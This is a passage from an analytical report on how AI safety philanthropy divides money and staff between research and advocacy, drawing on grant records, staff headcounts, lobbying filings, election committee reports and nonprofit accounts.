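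If pledges are left out, the midpoint for technical research falls from 11% to 3%, and advocacy rises from 37% to 45%. The drop does not mean the technical groups were judged less worthy, because applicants could choose to take some of their funding as pledges, and the fund's software gave those who did a boost to account for the extra money a pledge would attract.

### The 2026 round and its tracks

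The fund's main round for 2026 was almost twice as large. Manifund found that the fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants to 114 organisations, compared with the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. The fund first announced $64.58 million at the end of September, revised the total down within about two weeks, and warns that details may still change.

The growth came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who is to provide $29.03 million. Tallinn is to provide $34.10 million, about the same as the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. Moskovitz is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, so the 2026 recommendations are weaker evidence of a separate donor's priorities than earlier rounds were. Tallinn's giving may still have grown, because he also offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if others matched it.

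The fund reports its results by track.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 14.97 | 13.49 |
| Freedom track | 13.99 | 31.22 |
| Fairness track | 1.80 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average evaluator | 3.58 | 10.40 |

A track is a group of evaluators, not a category of work. The fund asks each group to pay special attention to a particular value, which can justify different kinds of work. When the fund was looking for evaluators for 2026, its examples of relevant work included legal action against monopolies in AI, diplomacy, and developing AI for people with little power.

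Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators also recommend money for applications outside their own track. According to the fund, evaluators in all three tracks consider every application that is guaranteed eligibility. In 2025, applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. But the Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, including money for applications that targeted neither value.

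The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, got $445,000 from the Main track and $228,000 from Freedom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $46,000 from Main and $1,561,000 from Freedom. Two of the six Main evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute and presumably could not judge its application, which may partly explain why most of its money came from Freedom.

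The fund expected the Freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million for 2026, but the track recommended $31.22 million. That does not mean that half the money went to defending freedom, or to any one tactic. The published list also differs from what the evaluators wanted, because the organisation that runs the process did not put forward some of the grants they recommended, amid disputes that included its objection to work likely to inflame public debate. If those disputes mostly affected campaigning groups, advocacy's share of the 2026 list would be smaller than the evaluators intended.

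## Counting staff instead of dollars

Records of general support grants do not show what the money paid for, but the people it funds usually have job titles. In spring 2025, Jason Green-Lowe used those titles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. (Two half-time employees make one full-time equivalent.) *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), his series of seven posts that includes the count, urges donors to fund more political advocacy.

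Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer because he ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund. The first post in the series was partly an appeal for donations. The group has since closed.

### How Green-Lowe counted

Green-Lowe counted staff using organisations' public websites and, to some extent, LinkedIn. He classed anyone called a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone with a title like "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers according to the work of the people they supervised, and support staff according to their organisation's mix of research and advocacy. He counted people who seemed to work on AI governance only part of the time as half.

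He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most students, and the staff of groups devoted to field-building, fundraising or conferences. He included people with many different views, as long as they seemed to favour some active governance of AI. Some of them would not say they work on AI safety, and their employers may receive no money from AI safety donors, so the ratio covers a wider group than those donors support.

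Green-Lowe did not publish the names. Some organisations present themselves as mainstream think tanks and don't want to appear on a list of AI safety groups, and he thought a row about privacy would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people with a good reason to see it, after a video call. Without the list, readers can't check how he classified any particular person, though he said it took him only a few hours to make and others could easily repeat the work. He expected some mistakes but was confident that his method would give a true ratio between 3 and 4.

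### How far the ratio moves

Some of Green-Lowe's exclusions raise the ratio and others lower it. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to need jobs in other fields soon, and Epoch AI's 22 staff because they mostly predict trends in AI rather than study how to govern it. He also left out researchers based in Britain, although he thought much of their work applied to American policy. He named 64 of them: 32 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

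| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add the 64 British-based researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| All three additions | 288.5 | 65.75 | 4.4 |

The British addition is the least convincing because Apollo tests AI models, the kind of technical work Green-Lowe excludes elsewhere. Without Apollo's 20 staff, the ratio in that row falls from 4.8 to 4.4.

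Job titles could affect the ratio more than any of these exclusions. A policy analyst at a Washington think tank may spend much of the week talking to congressional staff. If 30 of the 202.5 researchers belonged in the other group, the ratio would be 2.0, because each move shrinks one group and enlarges the other.

Green-Lowe himself adjusted for the advocacy that researchers do. He assumed that they spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, who can practise a pitch hundreds of times and afford an office near the Capitol. That subtracts about 20 people from the researchers and adds 10 to the advocates, leaving roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8 to 1. The 10% is a guess, though he called it somewhat generous. Even if researchers were as effective as professionals, they would have to spend 36% of their time on advocacy for it to equal research in staff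 time.

### Other headcounts

Stephen McAleese, who compiled the funding overview, also counted staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents worldwide. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications.

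McAleese labels each non-technical organisation by its type of work. In the table, governance organisations have 223 staff in total, research organisations have 161, advocacy organisations have 79, and those working on forecasting, whistleblower support or monitoring of AI companies have 26. Advocacy organisations employ 16% of the non-technical staff and 7% of the whole field.

To compare this with Green-Lowe's count, we can combine governance and research and exclude the 85 people at the EU, British and American government bodies. That gives 299 researchers to 79 advocates, or 3.8 to 1, close to his 3.6. The agreement is partly luck, because the ratio can change a lot with how a few organizations are counted. McAleese counts all 18 staff of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, as advocates, whereas Green-Lowe described some of them as researchers. Counting all 18 as researchers would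 raise the ratio from 3.8 to 5.2. McAleese's table also leaves out the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Adding the 34 employees Brodski later found there would instead lower the ratio from 3.8 to 2.6, although the table also omits research groups such as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Readers of McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought some of its counts were too high and others too low. The table lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Another commenter objected that the post counts people at AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics who do safety research without calling it that. McAleese agreed with this. The counts for company teams also look low, at 40 people for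 Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. One reader believed that DeepMind's team had more than 40.

The numbers are less reliable for measuring change over time. McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so the non-technical share seems to have grown from 25% to 45% in three years. But the non-technical organisations in the 2025 table that already existed in 2022 now have 294 staff. Unless they have nearly tripled in size, the 2022 estimate missed many people, and the non-technical share grew less than it seems. McAleese's graphs of past growth don't show which happened, because they give each organisation its present size for every year since its founding.

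80,000 Hours has published totals that differ even more. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton 2023) raised its estimate from 300 to 400. Three years later, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gave a figure of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. That is at least twice McAleese's total of 1,100 from five months earlier. The field was growing, but not fast enough to double in five months, so most of the gap must come from differences in who is counted as working on the problem.

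Trainees make it even harder to decide whom to count. One field-builder estimates that technical research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the whole field, and that governance fellowships will train perhaps several hundred. Many technical fellows spend only a few months in a programme, so counting them all as staff would exaggerate both the size of the field and its technical share.

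### Whether advocates should outnumber researchers

Green-Lowe argued that the ratio is backwards. He saw the main problem in AI governance as companies profiting from the early release of dangerous systems, which only political pressure will change. He argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more persuasive, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is worth having among 1,000 builders but a crew of two needs both people to build.

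He ranked work by its distance from the companies' decisions. Officials who pass or enforce rules affect companies directly, and advocates who persuade those officials are one step away. People who draft bills or run polls are two steps away, and he thought perhaps 10% or 20% of the field should do that. Comments on other people's proposals are three steps away, and papers that make general predictions or classify risks are four. His examples of the last kind included a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommended further research.

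A simple model shows how much the argument depends on this view of research. Suppose the field's influence is the number of advocates multiplied by how effective each one is, and that 1% more researchers make every advocate *k*% more effective. For a fixed number of people, influence is then greatest with *k* researchers per advocate. The existing ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would be right only if *k* were 3.6, which is hard to believe. If research has diminishing returns, *k* is below 1 and there should be more advocates than researchers, as Green-Lowe says.

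But the model assumes that research is useful only to advocates. Governance researchers also advise officials and companies directly, and some later join governments. They may also find that a popular proposal would do harm, in which case more advocates for it would make things worse. On the other hand, advocates can use a good paper for years, so the field may already have more ideas than it can promote. Green-Lowe wrote another post about policy ideas that nobody was promoting.

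He gave little evidence that most research is too abstract, discussing five papers and otherwise relying on his own impression of the field. The headcount doesn't show how much research is abstract either, because a policy analyst who drafts bills and one who writes general theory have the same title. Some of the 202.5 researchers may already be doing work that he wants more of.

A commenter who broadly agreed with him thought research still mattered because the field lacked good enough answers. Open Philanthropy had earlier had a similar worry, that it often could not tell whether a policy would help or hurt. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe replied that some measures are clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to consult an insurer, auditor or regulator before it releases a billion-dollar model. That is a fair answer for modest measures, but the unanswered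 questions matter more for ambitious proposals.

Another reader warned that advocacy can make AI safety a partisan cause. The reader thought safety advocates had created lasting Republican opposition by working with the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last. He said the mistake was to back a measure that only one party supported, and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both.

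Researchers may also be unable to switch to advocacy. One commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* wrote that few people have the skills for both AI research and political advocacy, but the commenter was thinking of technical research and withdrew the objection on learning that Green-Lowe meant governance research. Green-Lowe wrote that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that such people are uncommon among researchers. He still wanted as many academic researchers as possible to become advocates and thought retraining would be worthwhile even if it took months, but he gave no evidence of how many had succeeded. If few can, donors would have to hire new people to change the ratio. It would take about 147 more advocates to match the number of researchers he counted.

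Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, took the argument further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), proposing one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three. Segerie admits an interest in the question, since CeSIA does this kind of work. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie takes this to mean that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from many people. It could also mean that each extra advocate achieves little. The study was about voters, so it can't settle which reading is right for ministers and their staff.

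Segerie also combined the two headcounts, applying Green-Lowe's American ratio to McAleese's 500 people worldwide, and concluded that only about a fifth were "knocking on doors". That would be 108 people, compared with 79 in McAleese's own advocacy category. Part of the difference is that McAleese's total includes 85 officials, whom Green-Lowe left out. Without them, the same calculation gives about 90.

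A professional advocate who supported Segerie's post pointed out that some research makes advocacy more effective. Corporate lobbyists use detailed data on their audiences, and the wrong message can harden opposition. Sorting staff by job title would count the people who collect such data as researchers, although their work is meant to help advocates.

### What staff numbers say about money

Even an exact headcount would not show how donors divide their money, because an advocate can cost far more or far less than a researcher. On Brodski's rough guess of $20 million a year for 34 employees, Americans for Responsible Innovation costs about $590,000 per employee. If every American advocate cost that much and a governance researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, research would get 1.9 times as much money as advocacy rather than 3.6 times.

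Protest groups cost much less per person. McAleese lists 20 full-time equivalents at PauseAI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.5 million for its global organisation in 2026, or about $75,000 each. If every advocate cost that much, research would get more than 14 times as much money as advocacy. The real ratio lies somewhere in between, depending on whether the advocates are mostly Washington professionals or activists.

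Headcounts also lag behind grants. McAleese counted ten people at Redwood Research in 2025, and a year later Coefficient Giving's staff had recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. That would be more than $3.5 million a year for each of those ten people, so the money must be meant for many new employees, computing power, or both.

Some of what donors fund requires almost no staff. A technical group may spend heavily on computing, and two people can run an advertising campaign that costs millions. An advocacy group may hire an outside lobbying firm, whose lobbyists appear on the firm's website and not the group's. Green-Lowe's method would not count them, although their fees may appear in the group's lobbying reports.

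## Lobbying and election spending in public filings

US law requires organisations that lobby Congress to file quarterly reports of their lobbying spending. Nonprofits also file a yearly tax return, and political committees report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Because false statements can bring penalties, these figures are generally better evidence than an outsider's guess. But each report follows a legal definition that leaves out much of what donors mean by advocacy.

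### What a lobbying report contains

The American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity, hires a lobbying firm called Allegiance Strategies. The firm's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Nathan Parsons-Schwarz signed in April, requires a good-faith estimate of income from the client, rounded to the nearest $10,000, along with the bills concerned, the parts of government contacted and the lobbyists' names. For the next quarter, Allegiance Strategies (2026) reported $30,000 and one lobbyist. Both reports list the same bills, many of them 2023 bills that lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The firm probably copies the list from one report to the next, so it is weak evidence of what the lobbyist discussed.

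An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff reports its lobbying expenses, and can use the definition of lobbying in the lobbying law, the tax rules for charities or the tax rules for business expenses. Unlike the lobbying law, the tax definitions include state legislation and appeals to the public, but they count less contact with executive branch officials. Two groups that do identical work can therefore report different amounts.

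Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a Washington advocacy group, chose the lobbying-law definition when it reported $230,000 in lobbying for the third quarter of 2024. Its report names two lobbyists, a former chief of staff to a senator and a former chief economist of a Senate committee. The report covers three issue areas but gives only one total. This makes little difference for a group that works only on AI, but it makes AI spending hard to isolate for Meta or Microsoft, which lobby on many other subjects.

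ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation that republishes lobbying filings, notes that groups below a spending threshold need not disclose their lobbying. It also warns that some organisations include costs that don't belong in the filings, such as lobbying of state governments.

### What safety-minded groups report

Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying filings, puts lobbying spending by Americans for Responsible Innovation at $2.81 million since April 2024. It lists payments totalling $980,000 to three outside firms ($600,000, $240,000 and $140,000). An organisation with its own lobbyists must include such fees in the expenses it reports, and the firms report the same money as income. If the $2.81 million counts these fees twice, the real total is $1.83 million.

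If the total runs to the end of 2025, it covers seven quarters and averages either $401,000 or $261,000 a quarter. The $230,000 in the 2024 filing is closer to the lower figure, but one quarter isn't enough to show which is right. A fair estimate for 2025 is between $1.0 million and $1.6 million.

The AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress about the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence, is much smaller. Congress.wiki, another website built on the filings, lists $130,000 in lobbying spending across four reports, all through one outside firm. The table compares these groups with the Center for AI Policy and two companies.

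| Organisation | Reported federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $1.83 million to $2.81 million | From April 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy | $483,720 | December 2023 to March 2025 |
| AI Policy Network | $130,000 | Four filings |
| American Security Fund | $30,000 | April to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | April to June 2026 |
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | April to June 2026 |

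Anthropic's figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which also reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta's figure comes from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. Anthropic spent about as much in three months as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in nearly two years, on the lower estimate.

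Funders also lobby. Legis1 found that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Coefficient Giving's 501(c)(4) arm, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to the same firm. Neither report lists an issue area, so the spending may have been unrelated to AI. The total is $220,000, or $110,000 if one report duplicates the other.

### The claim of $310,000 against $100 million

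The writer who searched Coefficient Giving's list for policy grants also claimed in 2026 that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. The writer argued that donors should therefore favour lobbying groups over research, because companies will adopt costly safety measures only if the law requires it.

The $310,000 figure is far too low if Americans for Responsible Innovation counts as a safety group. If the group had spent only that much in 2025, then even on the lower total of $1.83 million it would have spent about $1.3 million in two quarters of 2024, the quarters before and after one in which it reported $230,000, which is hard to believe. The figure might be right for groups concerned only with catastrophic risk, which would exclude Americans for Responsible Innovation because it also works on present harms.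 But the same writer cited Open Philanthropy's grant to that group as the one notable case of a safety funder supporting a 501(c)(4).

The industry figure is right, if a little low, but it measures outside lobbying firms' income from AI-related work rather than industry spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts that income at almost $130 million in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter. The total omits spending on the companies' own lobbying staff and includes clients that are not AI companies. According to Bloomberg Government, the AI clients of one large firm, Holland & Knight, include both the driverless car company Waymo and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critic of the technology industry.

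Totals for particular companies, by contrast, are too broad because they cover lobbying on every subject. Fortune (2026), citing an analysis by Issue One, reported that eleven leading technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that went on matters such as social media rules. Adding company totals to lobbying firms' income would also count twice the fees that companies pay those firms.

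With the better estimates, outside firms' AI income was about 80 to 125 times what the largest safety-minded group spent, compared with more than 320 times in the original claim. Adding the smaller safety groups would narrow the gap a little more, but it would still be enormous, so the writer's main point still holds.

*Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025. They made up a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and the vast majority represented corporate interests. The count includes anyone who reported AI work even once, including on data centres or driverless cars, so it is a better measure of how widely companies now care about AI policy than of how much effort they put into any one bill.

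Calling all of this "industry" also hides disagreement among companies. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards, which some safety groups also lobby on. Its spending belongs in an industry total, but subtracting it from the safety side's influence would be a mistake.

### Nonprofit tax returns

Form 990, the nonprofit tax return, gives total income and spending, the pay of senior staff, and a description of the main programmes. Schedule I lists grants to other US organisations, so an analyst can look for regranted money in the recipients' accounts. Schedule C covers political activity.

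Schedule C is most useful for charities, which lobby least, because they must state how much they spent on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) that collects no membership dues generally need not. Its return does have a line for fees paid to outside lobbyists, but this excludes the pay of employees who lobby. Schedule B lists large donors, but the public version omits their names unless the filer is a private foundation or a political organisation. Private foundations must also list every grant they make, so a foundation's gift to a 501(c)(4) is public even though the recipient doesn't name the foundation. Individuals don't have to publish a list of their gifts.

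The returns also come out late. According to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had revenue of $718,870 in 2023, and its return reached the tax authorities on 15 November 2024. Cause IQ added the figures in January 2025, so a gift made in January 2023 would have taken two years to appear there.

For a fast-growing group, the delay can make the tax return almost useless. The latest figures in Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* are for 2023, when the group had income of $501,673, expenses of $23,064 and no employees. Open Philanthropy gave the group $3 million the next year. Brodski roughly guesses that it now spends more than $20 million a year, nearly 900 times its 2023 expenses.

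If Brodski is right, the lobbying reports also cover only a small part of the group's work, since $1.0 million to $1.6 million a year is 5% to 8% of a $20 million budget. The rest would go on research, media work, events and meetings that the law doesn't count as lobbying. Measuring advocacy by lobbying reports would leave out more than nine tenths of the group's budget, and counting the whole budget as advocacy would include its research staff.

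### State and foreign registers

Much American AI legislation now starts in the states, each with its own disclosure rules. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical article in the conservative Washington Examiner, reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, not counting staff time. They supported a bill that would require safety plans from companies that run chatbots. Encode, an advocacy group, had earlier received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, so a combined total of Encode's and the institute's spending needs to subtract that grant to avoid counting it twice.

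A federal report that uses the lobbying-law definition should contain none of the Nebraska money. A group that concentrates on state bills, such as the Secure AI Project, would therefore look nearly idle in federal filings. Finding the full cost would require searching up to fifty state registers with different definitions and deadlines.

Foreign lobbying registers can add little, as the example of ControlAI shows. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and over 110 British lawmakers joined its call to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. But the British register of lobbyists covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so it leaves out briefings that an organisation's own staff give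 to members of parliament. It also records no amounts.

Germany's parliament asks lobbyists how much they spend. ControlAI registered there in January 2026, and its entry, last updated in November (Bundestag, 2026), lists zero euros of spending and no staff for February to December 2025. These figures cover German lobbying in the months before the group registered, so it could still have been busy elsewhere that year. The European Union's register collects the total budget and main funding sources of nonprofits that represent no commercial interests, so it is more useful for measuring their overall finances than their lobbying.

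### Election money in 2026

Sludge (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, had $125 million by February 2026. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, mainly on elections for state office. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), supports stronger oversight of AI. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), it works with three PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

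The two sides look much closer in these amounts than in lobbying. Leading the Future and Meta had $190 million between them, 2.4 times the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. But the dates differ by four months, and the amounts are announced totals of money raised or planned. Public First Action can also spend its money on lobbying and public education, so not all of the $80 million is election money.

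The best totals for actual spending run only to the end of June. By then the two biggest AI political groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress and raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The $200 million would fit Leading the Future and Public First Action together, in which case the $44 million includes money from both sides. These totals leave out the last four months before the election on 3 November. Committees had until 3 December to report their spending up to 23 November, and the last reports for the year are due at the end of January 2027.

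Adding up the committees' reports would overstate total spending, because they pass money to each other. Public First (2026), the PAC that supports candidates of both parties, reported receiving $3.41 million from April to June and paying out $3.36 million. About $3.3 million of that went to its sister committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Leading the Future passed $10 million each to Think Big PAC and American Mission PAC. Counting only payments for advertising and other campaign work avoids counting the same money twice.

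Federal Election Commission reports also omit some election-related spending. A 501(c)(4) can pay for advertisements about AI policy without reporting the cost to the commission, as long as the ads don't urge people to vote for or against a candidate and don't name one on television or radio shortly before the election.

### Company gifts and personal gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treats the gift as campaign money, but according to the source of the $310,000 claim, Public First Action may not use it in the midterm elections. If so, the gift funds advocacy but not the 2026 campaign.

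Anthropic's $20 million gift does not belong in a tally of philanthropy, because the company was spending its own money on rules that would govern it and its competitors. Anthropic may sincerely want those rules, but it also has a commercial interest in what they contain. Counting the gift would substantially change the split among research, policy and advocacy. It is more than half of everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, and about 26 times what that fund recommended for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

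Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, so the other $60 million came from elsewhere. According to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, the group need not disclose its donors, and Anthropic's gift is public because the company announced it. Some of the $60 million may have come from individuals who also give to AI safety research. Manifund's table of funders, which adds up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, has no row for this money. If all of it were counted as philanthropy, the total would rise by about 3%, and the whole increase would be for advocacy.

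By contrast, the Public First PAC's donors are on record. Much of its $3.41 million came from Anthropic executives and employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These gifts came from personal funds and were not tax-deductible, so they resemble Jaan Tallinn's gifts to advocacy groups more than they do Anthropic's $20 million. But the donors' wealth depends largely on Anthropic, so an analyst might reasonably put the gifts in a separate category.

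Press accounts can blur this difference. Built In says Leading the Future received millions from OpenAI, whereas Sludge says a large part of its money came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A gift from Brockman would be personal, and the committee's filings would show which account is right.

Ordinary PACs can't accept such large gifts and are much smaller. ARI PAC (2026), the committee of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had $19,530 at the start of 2026.

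### What the same gift costs the donor

The source for the $310,000 claim also compares the after-tax cost of giving to a charity and to a 501(c)(4). If a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity, the deduction, which excludes the first 0.5% of income, saves the donor $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. A $658,750 gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor the same amount because it is not deductible.

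The charity receives 1.52 times as much money, so a donor who cares only about results should prefer the 501(c)(4) if a dollar there does more than 1.52 times as much good as a dollar at the charity. The tax calculation can't show whether it does, but the writer thinks so because most large funders can't or won't support lobbying.

Gifts that are small relative to income face no such penalty. If a donor earns $3 million and gives $15,000, the whole gift falls within the first 0.5% of income, so it costs $15,000 wherever it goes. State taxes can increase the charity's advantage, and gifts of shares need a different calculation because of capital gains tax. The comparison doesn't apply to money already in a private foundation, because the donor has already taken the deduction and the foundation can't pay for lobbying.

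This affects how we should read the split between research and advocacy. If the donor in the example gives $1 million to a research charity and $658,750 to a lobbying group, the two gifts cost the donor the same, but grant records would show about 60% for research and 40% for advocacy.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its model bill would have required developers of the most advanced systems to obtain licences, and independent auditors would have checked the systems. The center closed in 2025 when its money ran out.

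The group used only its own lobbyists. It reported spending $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, and Legis1 put its total since December 2023 at $483,720 across nine filings. The group reported another $74,165 for the second quarter, which would bring that total to $557,885, but Legis1 then gave a total of $531,720 across eight filings since 2024. The two Legis1 pages may start from different dates, but summaries of the filings can differ by thousands of dollars even for a group this small.

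The figures for individual lobbyists are even more misleading. Legis1 credits each of the group's three lobbyists with the full value of every filing that names them, so together they appear to account for about $1.37 million, nearly three times what the organisation spent.

At the rate of early 2025, the group's reported lobbying was about $300,000 a year. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had ten staff. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year, including rent and other overheads, the whole budget was about $1.5 million, and reported lobbying was a fifth of it. No plausible salary would bring the budget down to $300,000. Much of the work was persuasion that the law does not count as lobbying, such as briefings, reports and events for congressional staff.

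According to a former employee, the group held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, along with eight briefings, which more than 150 staff attended. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. The former employee wrote that nobody really knows what impact the group had, since much of the work was meant to build relationships that would be useful later.

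The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the group several times, but few other institutions would. The former employee believed that every funder approached had at least briefly looked at the proposal. Some had reasons to refuse that were not specific to this group. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, does not fund 501(c)(4) groups, and the Long-Term Future Fund appeared never to have funded one.

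The former employee first blamed the closure on funders' bias towards research, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders, several of whom thought the group's own mistakes mattered more. It had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, it lacked technical expertise, and two founding members left over disagreements about direction. Funders also worried that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or use up limited time with officials. Both explanations could be true, because a funder that worries about political harm will be less patient with a badly managed advocacy group than with a badly managed research group.

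One closure can't show which explanation mattered more. Finding out would require comparing research and advocacy groups with similar management problems to see which kept their funding, and nobody seems to have done that. The case does show that a lobbying group could run out of money in a year when giving to AI safety was growing fast, so a large total does not mean every kind of work can find a donor.

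Other advocacy groups found donors, which suggests that funders did not reject advocacy altogether. Americans for Responsible Innovation grew to 34 employees, and Public First Action raised tens of millions the following year. Both had a broader message than the Center for AI Policy, which may have closed because donors were reluctant to fund blunt warnings about catastrophe. But the AI Policy Network also warns Congress about uncontrolled superintelligence, and an adviser to donors believed the network had secured funding for most of 2026.

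## Money for public communication and grassroots groups

Registered lobbying is a small part of advocacy, and grant titles rarely mention the rest. The accounts and tax returns of groups that run campaigns, make films and organise marches are better evidence of advocacy spending. The Future of Life Institute publishes more about its finances than most of these groups, and probably spends more than any other AI safety group on reaching the public.

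### The Future of Life Institute's own campaigns

The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and the 2025 figures come from its *Finances* web page, which is based on its audited accounts.

| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing, media and outreach | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
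| Staff | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Marketing, media and outreach rose from 6% of the institute's spending in 2023 to 13% in 2025. The label changed from "marketing and communication" to "media and outreach" in 2025, so some of the growth could come from reclassification.

This line may also leave out a lot of communication work. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax returns, the institute paid Bryson Gillette $1.12 million for communications services and Worldview Studio $426,000 for design and multimedia production in 2024. The return does not show whether the $1.9 million includes these fees, so the institute spent between $1.9 million and $3.4 million on communication that year, not counting its own staff.

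The low estimate for 2025 is the $5.8 million in the accounts. The high estimate is $10.3 million, which adds $2.8 million in fees and $1.7 million in staff costs. The fees assume that the two firms received the same 44% share of the institute's payments to outside contractors, advisers and accountants as in 2024. The staff costs assume that communication took a third of the 2025 total, since it took about a third of the institute's programme spending in Europe in 2024.

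The institute's advertising grew again in 2026. In February it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that "could spend up to $8 million", according to the press release (Hardin, 2026), starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news outlet, reported that $1.2 million was for television, streaming and online advertisements in that state. If each of the other four states got as much, the total would be $6 million, so the $8 million is better read as a maximum than as planned spending.

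Little of this money can appear in lobbying reports, because the institute, as a charity, may spend no more than $250,000 a year urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Most of the campaign's advertisements must therefore argue for regulation in general, even though they are meant to influence state lawmakers.

Estimators may also disagree about whether such a campaign counts as AI safety. The North Carolina advertisements are about protecting relationships, values and jobs. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Campaigners who want public attention therefore have good reason to talk about the other concerns. An estimator who counts only work on catastrophic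 risk would then exclude some of the spending, although the institute may be aiming to reduce that risk.

The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator has the same mixture. According to *Digital Media Accelerator*, it looks for creators who already have a following and can explain subjects such as misaligned goals, loss of control and the concentration of power in large technology companies. Because the payments go to creators, not charities, they are probably counted as contract fees or media costs, not as part of the $26.7 million in grants.

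### Eight grants out of $26.7 million

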